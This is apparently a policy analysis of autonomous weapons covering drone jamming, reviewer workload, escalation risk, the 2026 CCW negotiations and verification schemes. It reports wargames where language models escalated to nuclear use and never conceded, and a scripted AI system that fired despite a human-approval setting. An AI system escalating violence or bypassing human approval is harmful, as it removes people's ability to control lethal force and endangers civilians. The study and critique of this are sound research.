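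The difficult cases arise when jamming cuts the pilot's video link before the drone's software can lock onto a target. A developer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target fills only a few pixels. If the software can lock on from 500 metres but jamming cuts the link at two kilometres, the drone has to search by itself for the next 1.5 kilometres or give up. A better camera narrows this gap, but good sensors are expensive and are destroyed with the drone when it strikes.

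An enemy cannot jam the fibre-optic cable that some drones use as a control link. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts the share of drones with such cables at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia, though these are rough figures. The cables can be many kilometres long, but they cannot replace a radio link on a 200-kilometre flight.

#### Whether any drone chooses its own target

Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts, and concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. However, one of the developers said that both sides already had the capability but were not using it widely. Janes, a defence intelligence company, describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

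Kryzhanivska wrote on 5 December that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Three days earlier, Russia had hit Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. Those drones may not have chosen their own targets, since autonomous guidance can mean only that a drone navigates without satellites.

Weapons that can choose a target are therefore probably already in use, but outsiders do not know how often they choose one. A weapon needs only the capability to meet the characterisation, as the expert group understands paragraph 25. Some developers are also working on the most disputed use, singling out people. The company SkyFall has been testing software in Ukraine that does this, according to a June press report that The Lowdown Blog (2026) reprinted.

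For now, keeping a pilot can also make an attack more effective. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airfields in 2025, Russia repainted its aircraft and put tyres on them, which could confuse image-matching software. But the pilots' advantage is a weak basis for a permanent rule, because the software will improve.

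### Numbers

The United States and China both plan to send large fleets of uncrewed aircraft, boats and small submarines into the Pacific, according to Breaking Defense. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million competition for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for groups of drones. The same month, Chinese state television showed an experiment by a military university and said one soldier could control more than 200 drones.

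Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine also wants swarms, but that they have proved hard to build. Ukraine has a more urgent reason than the other two, because it is short of soldiers and Russia hunts its drone pilots. If one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once, fewer people would be at risk.

Controlling 200 drones can mean only giving them an area and a task, which takes far less of a person's attention than examining 200 attacks.

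#### How many reviewers an army needs

Let *λ* be the number of candidate targets an hour, *s* the hours needed to review each one, and *m* the number of reviewers. The load on the reviewers is:

load = *λs*/*m*

A load of 0.5 means reviewers are busy half the time. At a load above 1, targets arrive faster than reviewers can assess them, and the queue keeps growing. The table assumes 60 targets an hour. The average waits also assume that targets arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others.

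| Time per review | Reviewers | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 | 2 | The queue grows by 30 targets every hour |
| 2 minutes | 3 | 0.67 | Average wait of 53 seconds before review |
| 2 minutes | 4 | 0.5 | Average wait of 10 seconds before review |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 0.33 | Average wait of 10 seconds before review |

A commander whose only reviewer is falling behind can add two or three trained people to every shift, or tell the reviewer to spend 20 seconds on each target. Review time is the easiest thing to cut, because shortening it needs no extra staff and gives the lowest load in the table. The formula doesn't measure how many errors the reviewer catches, so a headquarters that tracks only its queue will see hurried review as an improvement.

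A few people can sometimes review the targets for a large number of drones. In August, President Volodymyr Zelensky called for Ukraine to increase its long-range strikes on Russia from more than 300 drones a day to 1,000, Kryzhanivska reports. Even if every drone had a different target, reviewing each target for two minutes would take about 33 hours of work a day. If that work were spread evenly over 24 hours, one reviewer on duty at all times could not keep up, but two would be busy only about 70% of the time. If all the drones arrived within four hours, Ukraine would need at least nine reviewers on duty. Many long-range targets, such as refineries, do not move, so planners can review them before launch.

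Bursts of targets are harder to review than a high daily total. If each target takes two minutes to examine, three reviewers who receive 96 at once need 64 minutes. An attacker can often stagger its strikes to avoid such bursts, but a defender cannot choose when a raid arrives. In air defence, one decision may therefore have to cover the response to a whole raid.

Adding reviewers does not help if the drone cannot send them a picture. A problem with radio links may be the real reason no person made the decision, even when an army blames the number of targets.

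### When a delay prevents a war

Waiting for a person can also be an advantage. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signalled an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz notes that if Petrov had trusted the system, nuclear war could easily have followed.

Automated forces might also escalate a conflict that neither government wants. Two groups of armed drones could each be programmed to answer an attack with 50% more shots than it received. If one drone fires a single shot by mistake and each reply takes two seconds, the twentieth reply comes after 40 seconds and involves about 3,300 shots. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each reply, twenty replies take more than three hours, which gives the two governments time to talk.

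In this example, the rule for replying causes the escalation. If each side answered with fewer shots than it received, the exchange would die out however fast the drones were. But speed removes the time someone would need to notice a bad rule and stop it.

Stock markets had a similar problem in the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% within minutes, then recovered in less than an hour. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, takes the comparison from Paul Scharre and calls the military version a "flash war". A stock exchange can suspend trading and cancel some transactions, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

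This danger may be exaggerated. Horowitz points out that militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of escalation. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think. An automatic response might prevent an attack by making a threat more believable. Keating describes a thought experiment of Horowitz's in which President John F. Kennedy enforces the 1962 blockade of Cuba with weapons programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. The Soviet Union would have had less reason to think Kennedy was bluffing, but a malfunction could have started the war the blockade was meant to avoid.

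Horowitz concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question for nuclear forces. He expects governments to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their nuclear weapons would survive a first strike.

#### Wargames with human players

RAND, an American research organisation, examined the problem in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Yuna Wong, the lead author, describes the setting in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems.

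The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that players in the game had not intended. Wong had wondered whether people would care if robots only destroyed each other, but the fighting went on to kill people, and the first deaths made the crisis much more heated. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, which is worrying because it takes people out of decisions as a crisis gets worse.

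RAND called the work exploratory. A single game set in an imagined future can show a way for players to lose control, but not how likely that is. The game used no real autonomous weapons.

A larger game, reported in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), tested what experts do after a machine makes a mistake. It put 214 national security experts into 48 teams advising an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then used it regardless of their advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among Chinese maritime militia. The researchers gave teams different information about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training, but neither had a statistically significant effect on the teams' recommendations. This suggests that a weapon's test results, good or poor, might not change how willing advisers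 are to trust it.

Keating played a version of the game as an adviser to China's president. Every group kept a setting that required a person to give the final order to fire, but the AI system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship. The organisers had written the accident into the script, so the game is not evidence of how often human control fails. It does illustrate that a faulty program may bypass its own approval setting. A separate lock that the program cannot open would be safer.

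#### Wargames between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without knowing the other's choice.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

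The design of the games makes these figures unreliable as a forecast. The games sometimes simulated accidents by replacing a model's choice with a more severe action, but never with a milder one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the experiment, points out that this rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

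Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, write that games between language models are evidence about the models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They suggest that the models escalate partly because their training texts contain much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Newer models may behave differently.

The effect of deadlines still matters for decision support. A model that recommends restraint when there is plenty of time might recommend an attack as a deadline approaches, when its user has the least time to question the advice. Developers should therefore test such models with and without deadlines in otherwise identical scenarios.

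### Which attacks leave time for a decision

A person can decide on each attack if a picture of the target can reach them and they can finish reviewing it before the delay does too much harm. The time needed includes transmitting the picture, waiting in the queue and reviewing it.

| Attack | Main constraint | What is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery deep inside enemy territory | Few, since it cannot move | A decision on each target before launch |
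| Parked radar truck, with a working link | The drone's remaining fuel | A decision just before each strike |
| Truck that a pilot marks before jamming begins | No link in the last seconds | A decision on each strike, but no way to call it off |
| Vehicles that nobody has found yet, beyond any link | No picture reaches a person | Bounded delegation with a small area and a short time limit |
| Missiles approaching a ship | Seconds to respond | Bounded delegation with a supervisor who can stop the gun |
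| Large drone raid on a city | Many targets within minutes | Bounded delegation, with one decision for each raid |

The military objection is right about missiles approaching a ship and searches for moving vehicles where no link works. It is much weaker for fixed targets, for targets a drone can watch while it waits, and for queues that a few more reviewers could clear.

Whether there is time for a person to decide depends on the attack, not just the type of weapon, because the same drone could carry out several of these attacks. A commander needs to know how soon the target will escape or strike, whether the link will work when the decision is made, how many targets each reviewer will face at the busiest time, and how quickly civilians could arrive. If the link is unreliable and civilians could arrive within minutes, even bounded delegation may be too dangerous, and the army may have to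 give up the attack.

In a crisis between nuclear powers, the commander must also consider what a mistaken attack would start. A warship's crew can let its gun shoot down incoming missiles automatically and still require a person to approve any attack on the ship that launched them. The crew has only seconds to stop the missiles but can often wait before deciding whether to fire back.

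## Whether the rule can be written into law

The CCW talks are the best available test of whether states can agree on what human control requires. The main military powers all take part, and any of them can block a text. In September 2026 the participating states agreed on a report, but only after deleting several of its most specific clauses.

The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and informal meetings began the next year. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, and in 2023 the expert group affirmed that states must comply with humanitarian law throughout a weapon's life cycle, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. Neither text settled how much control people must have. Later in 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

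### What changed between the drafts

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE on LAWS, gathered states' proposals into a "rolling text", which he kept revising. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists versions from December 2025 and June 2026, two draft reports, and the final report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares the June text with the final report. The table also includes the December text, which the group had provisionally agreed.

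| Clause | 18 December 2025 | 5 June 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an autonomous weapon | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | "Functionally integrated" components | A combination "operating together" |
| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Number of attacks | One of the limits on a weapon's use | Kept | Deleted |
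| Mission parameters | The system cannot change them significantly without a person | No substantial change unless a person makes or approves it | Deleted, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
| Unforeseeable effects | No use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | Kept | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | All four present | All four deleted |
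| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring unlawful weapons | States refrain, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | States refrain | Deleted |
| Modified weapons | States review changes that affect targeting | Kept | Deleted |

Human Rights Watch notes that the report still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. But the report no longer mentions ethics or design and development, and Human Rights Watch thinks its scope shrank from all international law to international humanitarian law alone. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch described the scope more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict.

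### Who objected, and why

Israel and the United States opposed the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. Automatic transcripts of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), show that Israel wanted to keep the word "limited" and delete "anticipated". Israel argued that the law requires commanders to make reasonable efforts to assess civilian harm, and that the clause would add a new condition on the weapon itself, while the United States thought that another paragraph already covered the point. According to Hankyoreh 21, Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text and that nobody had objected to it before.

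Israel's worry seems overstated, because the ban applied only as far as IHL already required users to anticipate a weapon's effects. But the ban would have let critics object directly to the launch of a munition whose learning software may pick targets that nobody can foresee. With the ban deleted, they have to show that the attack was indiscriminate or that the commander failed to take feasible precautions.

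The dispute over predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability was partly about what the words mean. Russia found three of them unclear, and India and Israel objected to traceability and explainability. A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording the inputs and outputs of a weapon's software and how the weapon behaves, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. Turkey warned that nobody could guarantee absolute predictability in a system that learns, and Pakistan answered that it wasn't asking for that. France, Australia and Singapore suggested a qualifier such as "adequately".

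Pakistan gave the clearest defence of the four words. Commanders can judge a weapon's likely effects only if its behaviour is predictable and reliable, and investigators can establish who was to blame for a bad strike only if they can trace and explain what happened. For example, if a munition destroys a water tanker, a record of the camera image and the target profile it matched could show whether the profile was too loose or the officer chose the wrong area.

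Turkey had argued that the law on individual responsibility for such strikes was unsettled, and In den Bosch made a similar point. Of the four words, the chair's draft of 3 September removed only "explainability", but the adopted report contains none of them. The report does contain measures on accountability, so states have agreed that people must answer for these weapons but have not agreed to keep the records that would help identify those people.

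The chair's proposed revision dropped the limit on the number of attacks. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Denmark welcomed this. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the idea, but wanted the explicit limit back. It argued that requiring a new authorisation after a certain number of attacks is a practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions. Ireland, Portugal, Egypt, Nigeria and the ICRC also asked for the limit. China wanted to cut more, leaving only target types on the list. The deletion matters because limits on area and time do little to restrict scale. A swarm confined to one district for one hour could still make anywhere from two to 2,000 strikes.

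Several states also objected to barring a weapon from changing its own mission parameters, such as its search area. The United States called the clause problematic in practice and in law, and China feared that it would require constant human control. Israel argued that software may lawfully adjust a mission within limits that people set beforehand. It proposed forbidding only changes that would violate IHL, which would have removed the need for a person to be involved. Belgium, by contrast, worried that an employee of the manufacturer might approve a change, and wanted the approval to come from someone operating the system.

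It is unclear what happened to this clause. Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the deletions, but on the last afternoon Turkey was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters, according to that day's United Nations transcript. The group may have deleted the whole paragraph that evening or kept a weaker version that does not require a person's approval.

Turkey, Russia and Israel also wanted to delete the duty not to make or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Turkey argued that humanitarian law governs the use of weapons, and that only special treaties, such as the one on chemical weapons, ban their manufacture. Russia considered the duty pointless because legal reviews should already stop such weapons. France and South Korea would have accepted softer versions. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair, In den Bosch, explained that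 some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He therefore removed the clause and left the subject for future negotiations. Russia also called the review of modified weapons redundant, and the United States said it could not accept the paragraph on those reviews.

### Whether "control" has to be human

Belgium recalled that many states had first asked for *meaningful human control*, and that "human judgement and control" was already a concession. In September the chair reversed the order to "control and human judgement", so "human" no longer described "control". Pakistan objected that readers might conclude that "a machine could control itself".

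Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling a system while it operates. It argued that people can also exercise judgement when they design the system, plan the mission and activate the weapon. The United Kingdom supported the new order because an armed force controls its weapons through technical limits and procedures as well as the actions of individuals, and the British delegate thought the text should cover all of these.

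Suppose a drone's software cancels an attack when its camera detects a child. Finland's delegate described a similar function as the "self-control of the system". If such a function counts as control, a government could argue that the drone supplies the control and the officer who launched it hours earlier supplies the human judgement.

The next sentence in the chair's proposal, which began "Human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly", makes this reading difficult. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because of this sentence. Under it, people exercise control through the drone's software, and the drone itself is not in control. In den Bosch later told states that the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and judgement. The word order alone therefore probably doesn't let a machine do the controlling, but a state that copied only the phrase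 into its own rules would leave the question open.

The word "indirectly" may matter more. Sri Lanka called it a loophole because it could allow control to consist only of programming a weapon before its mission. The ICRC was less worried, since it holds that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

#### Judgement and the power to act on it

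In September 2025, Pakistan proposed a useful distinction between judgement and control, according to Hankyoreh 21. *Judgement* means assessing matters such as whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. *Control* means being able to act on those assessments, for example by starting or stopping an attack, changing the target, or setting the area and duration beforehand.

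An officer can exercise judgement without having control. Suppose an officer launches a munition at 6:00 and learns at 9:00 that families are moving into the search area. The officer correctly judges that the attack should stop, but cannot stop it because the munition has no data link. A 20-minute limit on the search would have let the officer exercise control in advance, because the search would have ended long before the families arrived.

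The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" that using the weapon would comply with the law. Pakistan feared that a good-faith decision before launch could then replace control, whatever the weapon could do afterwards. It distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from the capacity to act. Norway similarly objected that the sentence seemed to make a decision before activation enough in every case.

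Ireland proposed that people must keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a person may have only seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway had already suggested an amended version in informal talks the week before, explaining that people need this ability whenever the law requires a judgement, including a new judgement when circumstances change.

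Norway's wording is the most promising of these proposals. It would not require a person to interrupt a ship's gun mid-burst, but it would rule out a six-hour search over farmland if the law required new judgements during the search and nobody could make them. A short time limit could meet the requirement without a data link, because the weapon would stop before a new judgement was needed.

### Agreement on paragraph 25, with reservations

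According to the chair, the group considered basing paragraph 25 on a system's purpose or primary function, but chose instead to base it on what the system can do. This closes one loophole, because a government cannot exclude a drone that selects its own targets by calling it a reconnaissance system.

Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the new phrase "operating together" creates a different problem. Under the earlier wording, a component belonged to the weapon only if it was functionally integrated with it. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, since the battery can fire without the data. The chair said the new wording means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one drone may find a target, a second confirm it and a third attack, and these roles can change during the mission, so nobody could list all the parts of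 the weapon in advance.

The word "capable" widens the paragraph further. Read literally, it might cover a sensor that could help to attack a target but never has. States might then have to review ordinary surveillance equipment as part of a weapon, which Sari thinks they may not have intended. But a narrower definition would let an army split an autonomous weapon into several components and claim that none of them selects and attacks targets by itself.

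The paragraph also refers to attacks that result in loss of life. Under the December draft, a system could still qualify if someone used it only to injure people or destroy objects. The chair tried to preserve this by recording that any use of a system with the relevant capability falls within the characterisation. If states later copy paragraph 25 into a treaty, lawyers could use such statements to interpret it, but they would give the treaty's own words more weight.

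Turkey joined the consensus with a long list of reservations. It holds that the report creates no new obligations and that "must" refers only to obligations each state already has. It does not accept that these passages describe customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined. It said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty, and that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

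Turkey's position is consistent, and the report was never binding. But if every state reads "must" as Turkey does, a government that thinks it has no duty to limit its weapons will find no such duty in the report. The states would then have agreed mainly on vocabulary. That would still have some value for treaty drafters, who might otherwise spend years arguing about what they are regulating.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

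At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, states had to decide whether to turn these elements into a treaty. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the expert group will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

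The United States preferred voluntary norms, but in the September talks it listed three measures as always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It wanted to require other measures, such as the ability to call off an attack, only where feasible.

Russia holds that existing law is enough, and in September it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. China's position is less clear. It called human control a core element and asked for the old word order, but resisted several of the limits that would give control a definite meaning. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone.

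European states agree that some rules are needed but differ over how much to demand. Austria, Belgium and Ireland, along with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, led the push for a binding protocol. Austria warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle the remaining disputes. Norway and Switzerland stressed a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that could attract broad support. Germany accepted the September draft but said that a future instrument should cover manufacture and transfer, according to the United Nations transcript.

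Support for negotiations has grown quickly, though the available counts measure slightly different things. They come from Stop Killer Robots, including its August briefing (2026) and its November tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiating an instrument from the rolling text |
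| August 2026 | Over 70, including 66 CCW members | Negotiating an instrument from the rolling text |
| September 2026 | 76, including 70 CCW members | Moving to negotiations |
| November 2026 | 98 | A binding instrument; Jurist says "supporting or open to" one |

The 70 CCW members who supported negotiations in September were about 55% of the total, enough to win a majority vote but not to reach consensus. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in 2025, 156 states there voted for a resolution that asked CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The resolution also recognised that new technologies might help to protect civilians in some circumstances. States could support it without committing to a treaty, so the vote does not show that 156 governments would sign one.

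Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single state could then block the text, but the states most likely to build these weapons could stay away, as the United States, Russia and China did from both treaties. Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Staying in the CCW would keep these states in the negotiations, but any one of them could block an agreement.

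### When vague wording helps

Vague wording allowed 128 states to adopt a report, and a vaguely worded law can still be useful. The rule of proportionality forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, yet military lawyers apply it. Open wording can also outlast the technology it was written for. Ukraine's delegate called leaving terms undefined a possible strategy, but warned that states should adopt it knowingly. Norway thought that "human judgement and control" gave useful intuitive guidance even without a full definition.

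Several vague terms could combine into an excuse for doing nothing. Suppose a rule lets people exercise control "indirectly", through measures they "can" take "where appropriate" and "as feasible". An army that launches munitions for six hours with no data link could say that its control was indirect, that shorter limits were inappropriate for the mission, and that supervision was not feasible. Each claim might be reasonable by itself, but together they would allow the army to comply without limiting the weapon. When "as feasible" appeared in the draft of 3 September, Sri Lanka objected that it would turn a legal duty into a choice based on operational convenience.

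A rule can be vague about how strict a limit must be or about whether a limit is required at all. If every autonomous weapon must have a time limit, people can still argue over whether 20 minutes or two hours is reasonable, but a weapon with no limit clearly breaks the rule. Courts, military manuals and later agreements can narrow the range. If the rule merely lists time limits as one possible measure, even a weapon with no limit might comply. In September, the ICRC noted that the proposed measures set no specific thresholds, and argued that making them optional as well would leave them meaningless.

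The CCW has produced precise rules before. Its amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, requires that at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in 1,000 still work after 120 days. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the protocol. Ireland and the ICRC cited it in September to show that a CCW instrument can go beyond restating general law.

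Mines are an easier case in some ways. Engineers can test a timer under known conditions, whereas no single time limit on a search could suit both the open sea and a village. But states could agree on which limits a weapon must have and leave commanders to choose the values. For example:

*Before activating an autonomous weapon, its user must set and record the permitted target types, area, duration and number of attacks. The weapon must stop at any of these limits until a person authorises it to continue.*

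This clause would let a ship's crew set broad limits for a gun that fires only at missiles. It would also let a reckless commander set limits that are far too broad, so it would need to require limits narrow enough for the user to judge the likely effects. Lawyers would still argue about that requirement, but they would have a record of what the commander chose, and a weapon without the four limits would be unlawful however anyone interpreted "control".

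The December draft contained all the main elements of the rule, but the United States, Israel and Australia opposed making such measures compulsory in all circumstances, and any one of them can prevent consensus. Unless they change their position by 2028, the expert group will have to choose between keeping the measures optional and failing to agree. Even if the measures were compulsory, compliance would be hard to verify because an inspector cannot see a software limit by looking at a drone.

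## Whether human decision points would slow development and misuse

A treaty that required human decision points would give armies less reason to build autonomous weapons, because a weapon that has to wait for a person is worth less to them. But officials can more easily approve, buy and publicly defend such a weapon, and once an army owns it, a software change may be enough to let it attack without the person.

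### How the rule could slow development

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks the strongest military motive for autonomous weapons is probably their short reaction time. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* adds that the weapons can work without a constant radio link, ease shortages of front-line troops and, if cheap, be expendable. How much of these advantages an army would lose depends on which design the rule requires.

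| Advantage of an autonomous weapon | If a person approves each attack | If a person sets bounds beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Faster reaction | Mostly lost | Kept |
| Works without a radio link | Mostly lost | Kept until the time limit |
| Needs fewer operators | Partly lost | Mostly kept |
| Cheap enough to lose | Kept | Kept |

Requiring human approval of each attack would slow development more than bounded delegation would, because it removes most of an autonomous weapon's advantage over a piloted drone. For the same reason, an army at war would have the strongest motive to break this rule. Armies would accept bounded delegation more readily, but they would go on building much the same weapons.

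### How the rule could speed adoption

A dependable hand-off addresses many of the objections that lawyers, generals and voters raise, so it could help a hesitant government to buy its first system. Many governments already want to buy faster, and a SIPRI report presented at a side event listed by UNODA examines how states are changing their procurement to speed up the adoption of military AI, including autonomous weapons. Buyers also specify during procurement how people and machines will work together, so a standard hand-off could become another item in the contract.

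After a few years, such an army would have the aircraft, sensors and trained crews, along with a record of every proposal that an operator approved or refused. Developers could use that record to train software to make the same choices. If operators had approved 99% of proposals, an official would be tempted in a war to argue that they add little except delay. That argument might be wrong, because automation bias also produces high approval rates.

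Some supporters of requiring a human decision treat the requirement as temporary. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to supply Anthropic's AI for fully autonomous weapons for now, but said that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help make them more reliable. This position is consistent with worrying about errors and poor oversight, but it conflicts with the view that machines should never choose whom to kill.

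There is little evidence on the size of either effect. The balance probably depends on what an army would otherwise have bought. A good hand-off moves the army closer to autonomy if it would have bought a piloted drone, but restrains it if it would have bought a munition that picks its own targets. The second case fits the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine better, since all four are already developing autonomous systems, while the first fits a cautious government with no such programme.

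### Why compliance is hard to check

The same drone can attack with or without a person's decision, depending only on its software. Altmann notes that armed forces would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the inspectors found nothing wrong, the owner could install a different version afterwards.

A ban on all armed drones would be easier to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and the fittings that hold weapons under a wing. But Altmann counts around 40 countries that have armed uncrewed aircraft and expects none to give them up soon.

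A secret programme would still be hard to hide completely. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that an effective autonomous weapon needs extensive testing under its own control, and large-scale tests attract attention. This helps most in detecting large programmes that start from nothing, because an army that had used a weapon with a human decision point for years would already have much of the test data.

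### Sealed records of each attack

Since nobody can confirm in advance that a weapon will wait for a person, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether it did. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want a ban. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The weapon works only with codes that identify an operator and a commander.
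2. When the operator orders an attack, the station saves the part of the recording that covers the choice of target and the order. The state keeps this record.
3. Software computes a *hash* of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record even slightly. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
4. A tamper-proof device stores the hash with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because its design would be public.
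5. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs when the weapon fired.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the battle.
7. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record and computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the record is the original.

Suppose inspectors ask about a strike on a radar truck. The station logged an order at 11:40:02 and the drone fired three seconds later, which is consistent with a human decision. If the station had logged no order, the state would have to explain why.

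Altmann's 2024 article develops the scheme further by letting inspectors choose attacks at random as well as investigate suspicious ones. Inspectors could wait months for the records, until the data no longer mattered to the fighting. Grounds for suspicion might include reactions too fast for a person, or more separate groups of drones than the available operators could control. A munition that destroys itself would send its data to the control station before impact. Armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible.

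#### What the records would miss

Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Proving that the person thought about it is even harder. An operator who approved every target without looking would still leave a complete record of approvals. But the records would also show what was on the screen and for how long, so inspectors could see whether the operator spent two seconds or two minutes on each decision. This information might be more useful than proof that somebody pressed a button.

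Jamming is a more serious problem, because the weapon's glass box receives the hash over a radio link. If an enemy cuts the link just after the order, a lawful attack might look like a violation, and a state that had broken the rule could blame jamming. The scheme also works poorly for bounded delegation, because a record made at launch can show which limits an officer set, but inspectors would need data from the munition itself to know whether it stayed within them.

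Random checks are much better at catching repeated violations than a single one. If inspectors check a share *f* of all attacks, and *n* attacks broke the rule, the chance of picking at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Checking 2% of attacks gives a 2% chance of picking a single violation, but a 64% chance of picking at least one of 50. This assumes that inspectors receive the records of every attack. Random checks also would not stop a state that saves its violations for one decisive day, since the inspectors would find out months later.

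Altmann acknowledges that researchers still have to study ways to cheat and ways to counter cheating. The scheme is plausible but needs testing, and states could try it voluntarily before any treaty exists.

### The race as a game

Two rival states each choose whether to keep or drop the human decision point. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to state A and the second is its value to state B.

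| | B keeps it | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps it | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its decision point, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops its decision point, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. A does better by dropping it in both cases, and so does B. Both states therefore drop their decision points and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they would have got by keeping them.

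A penalty can change this. Let *p* be the chance that others detect a state that drops the decision point, and *F* the penalty it then suffers. Dropping it gains 1 whatever the rival does, and costs *pF* on average, so it stops paying when:

*pF* > 1

A penalty of about 1.6 is enough when the chance of detection is 64%, but at 20% the penalty must exceed 5, which is more than the game's best outcome is worth. No one seems likely to impose a penalty that large on a major power.

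Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect records, inspections and national intelligence together to make the risks of cheating outweigh its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". That description was more accurate in 2013 than it is now that armies have seen jamming defeat piloted drones in Ukraine.

A rival can punish cheating by dropping its own decision point, so the penalty does not have to come from a court or the UN. Suppose the states play the game every year for 20 years, and A cheats secretly for five years before B finds out and does the same. Compared with both complying throughout, A gains 1 a year for five years and then loses 1 a year for 15. A comes out ahead only if its cheating stays secret for more than half of the 20 years. The threat of retaliation is weak in a war that either side expects to be decided within months, which is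 also when a faster weapon is most valuable.

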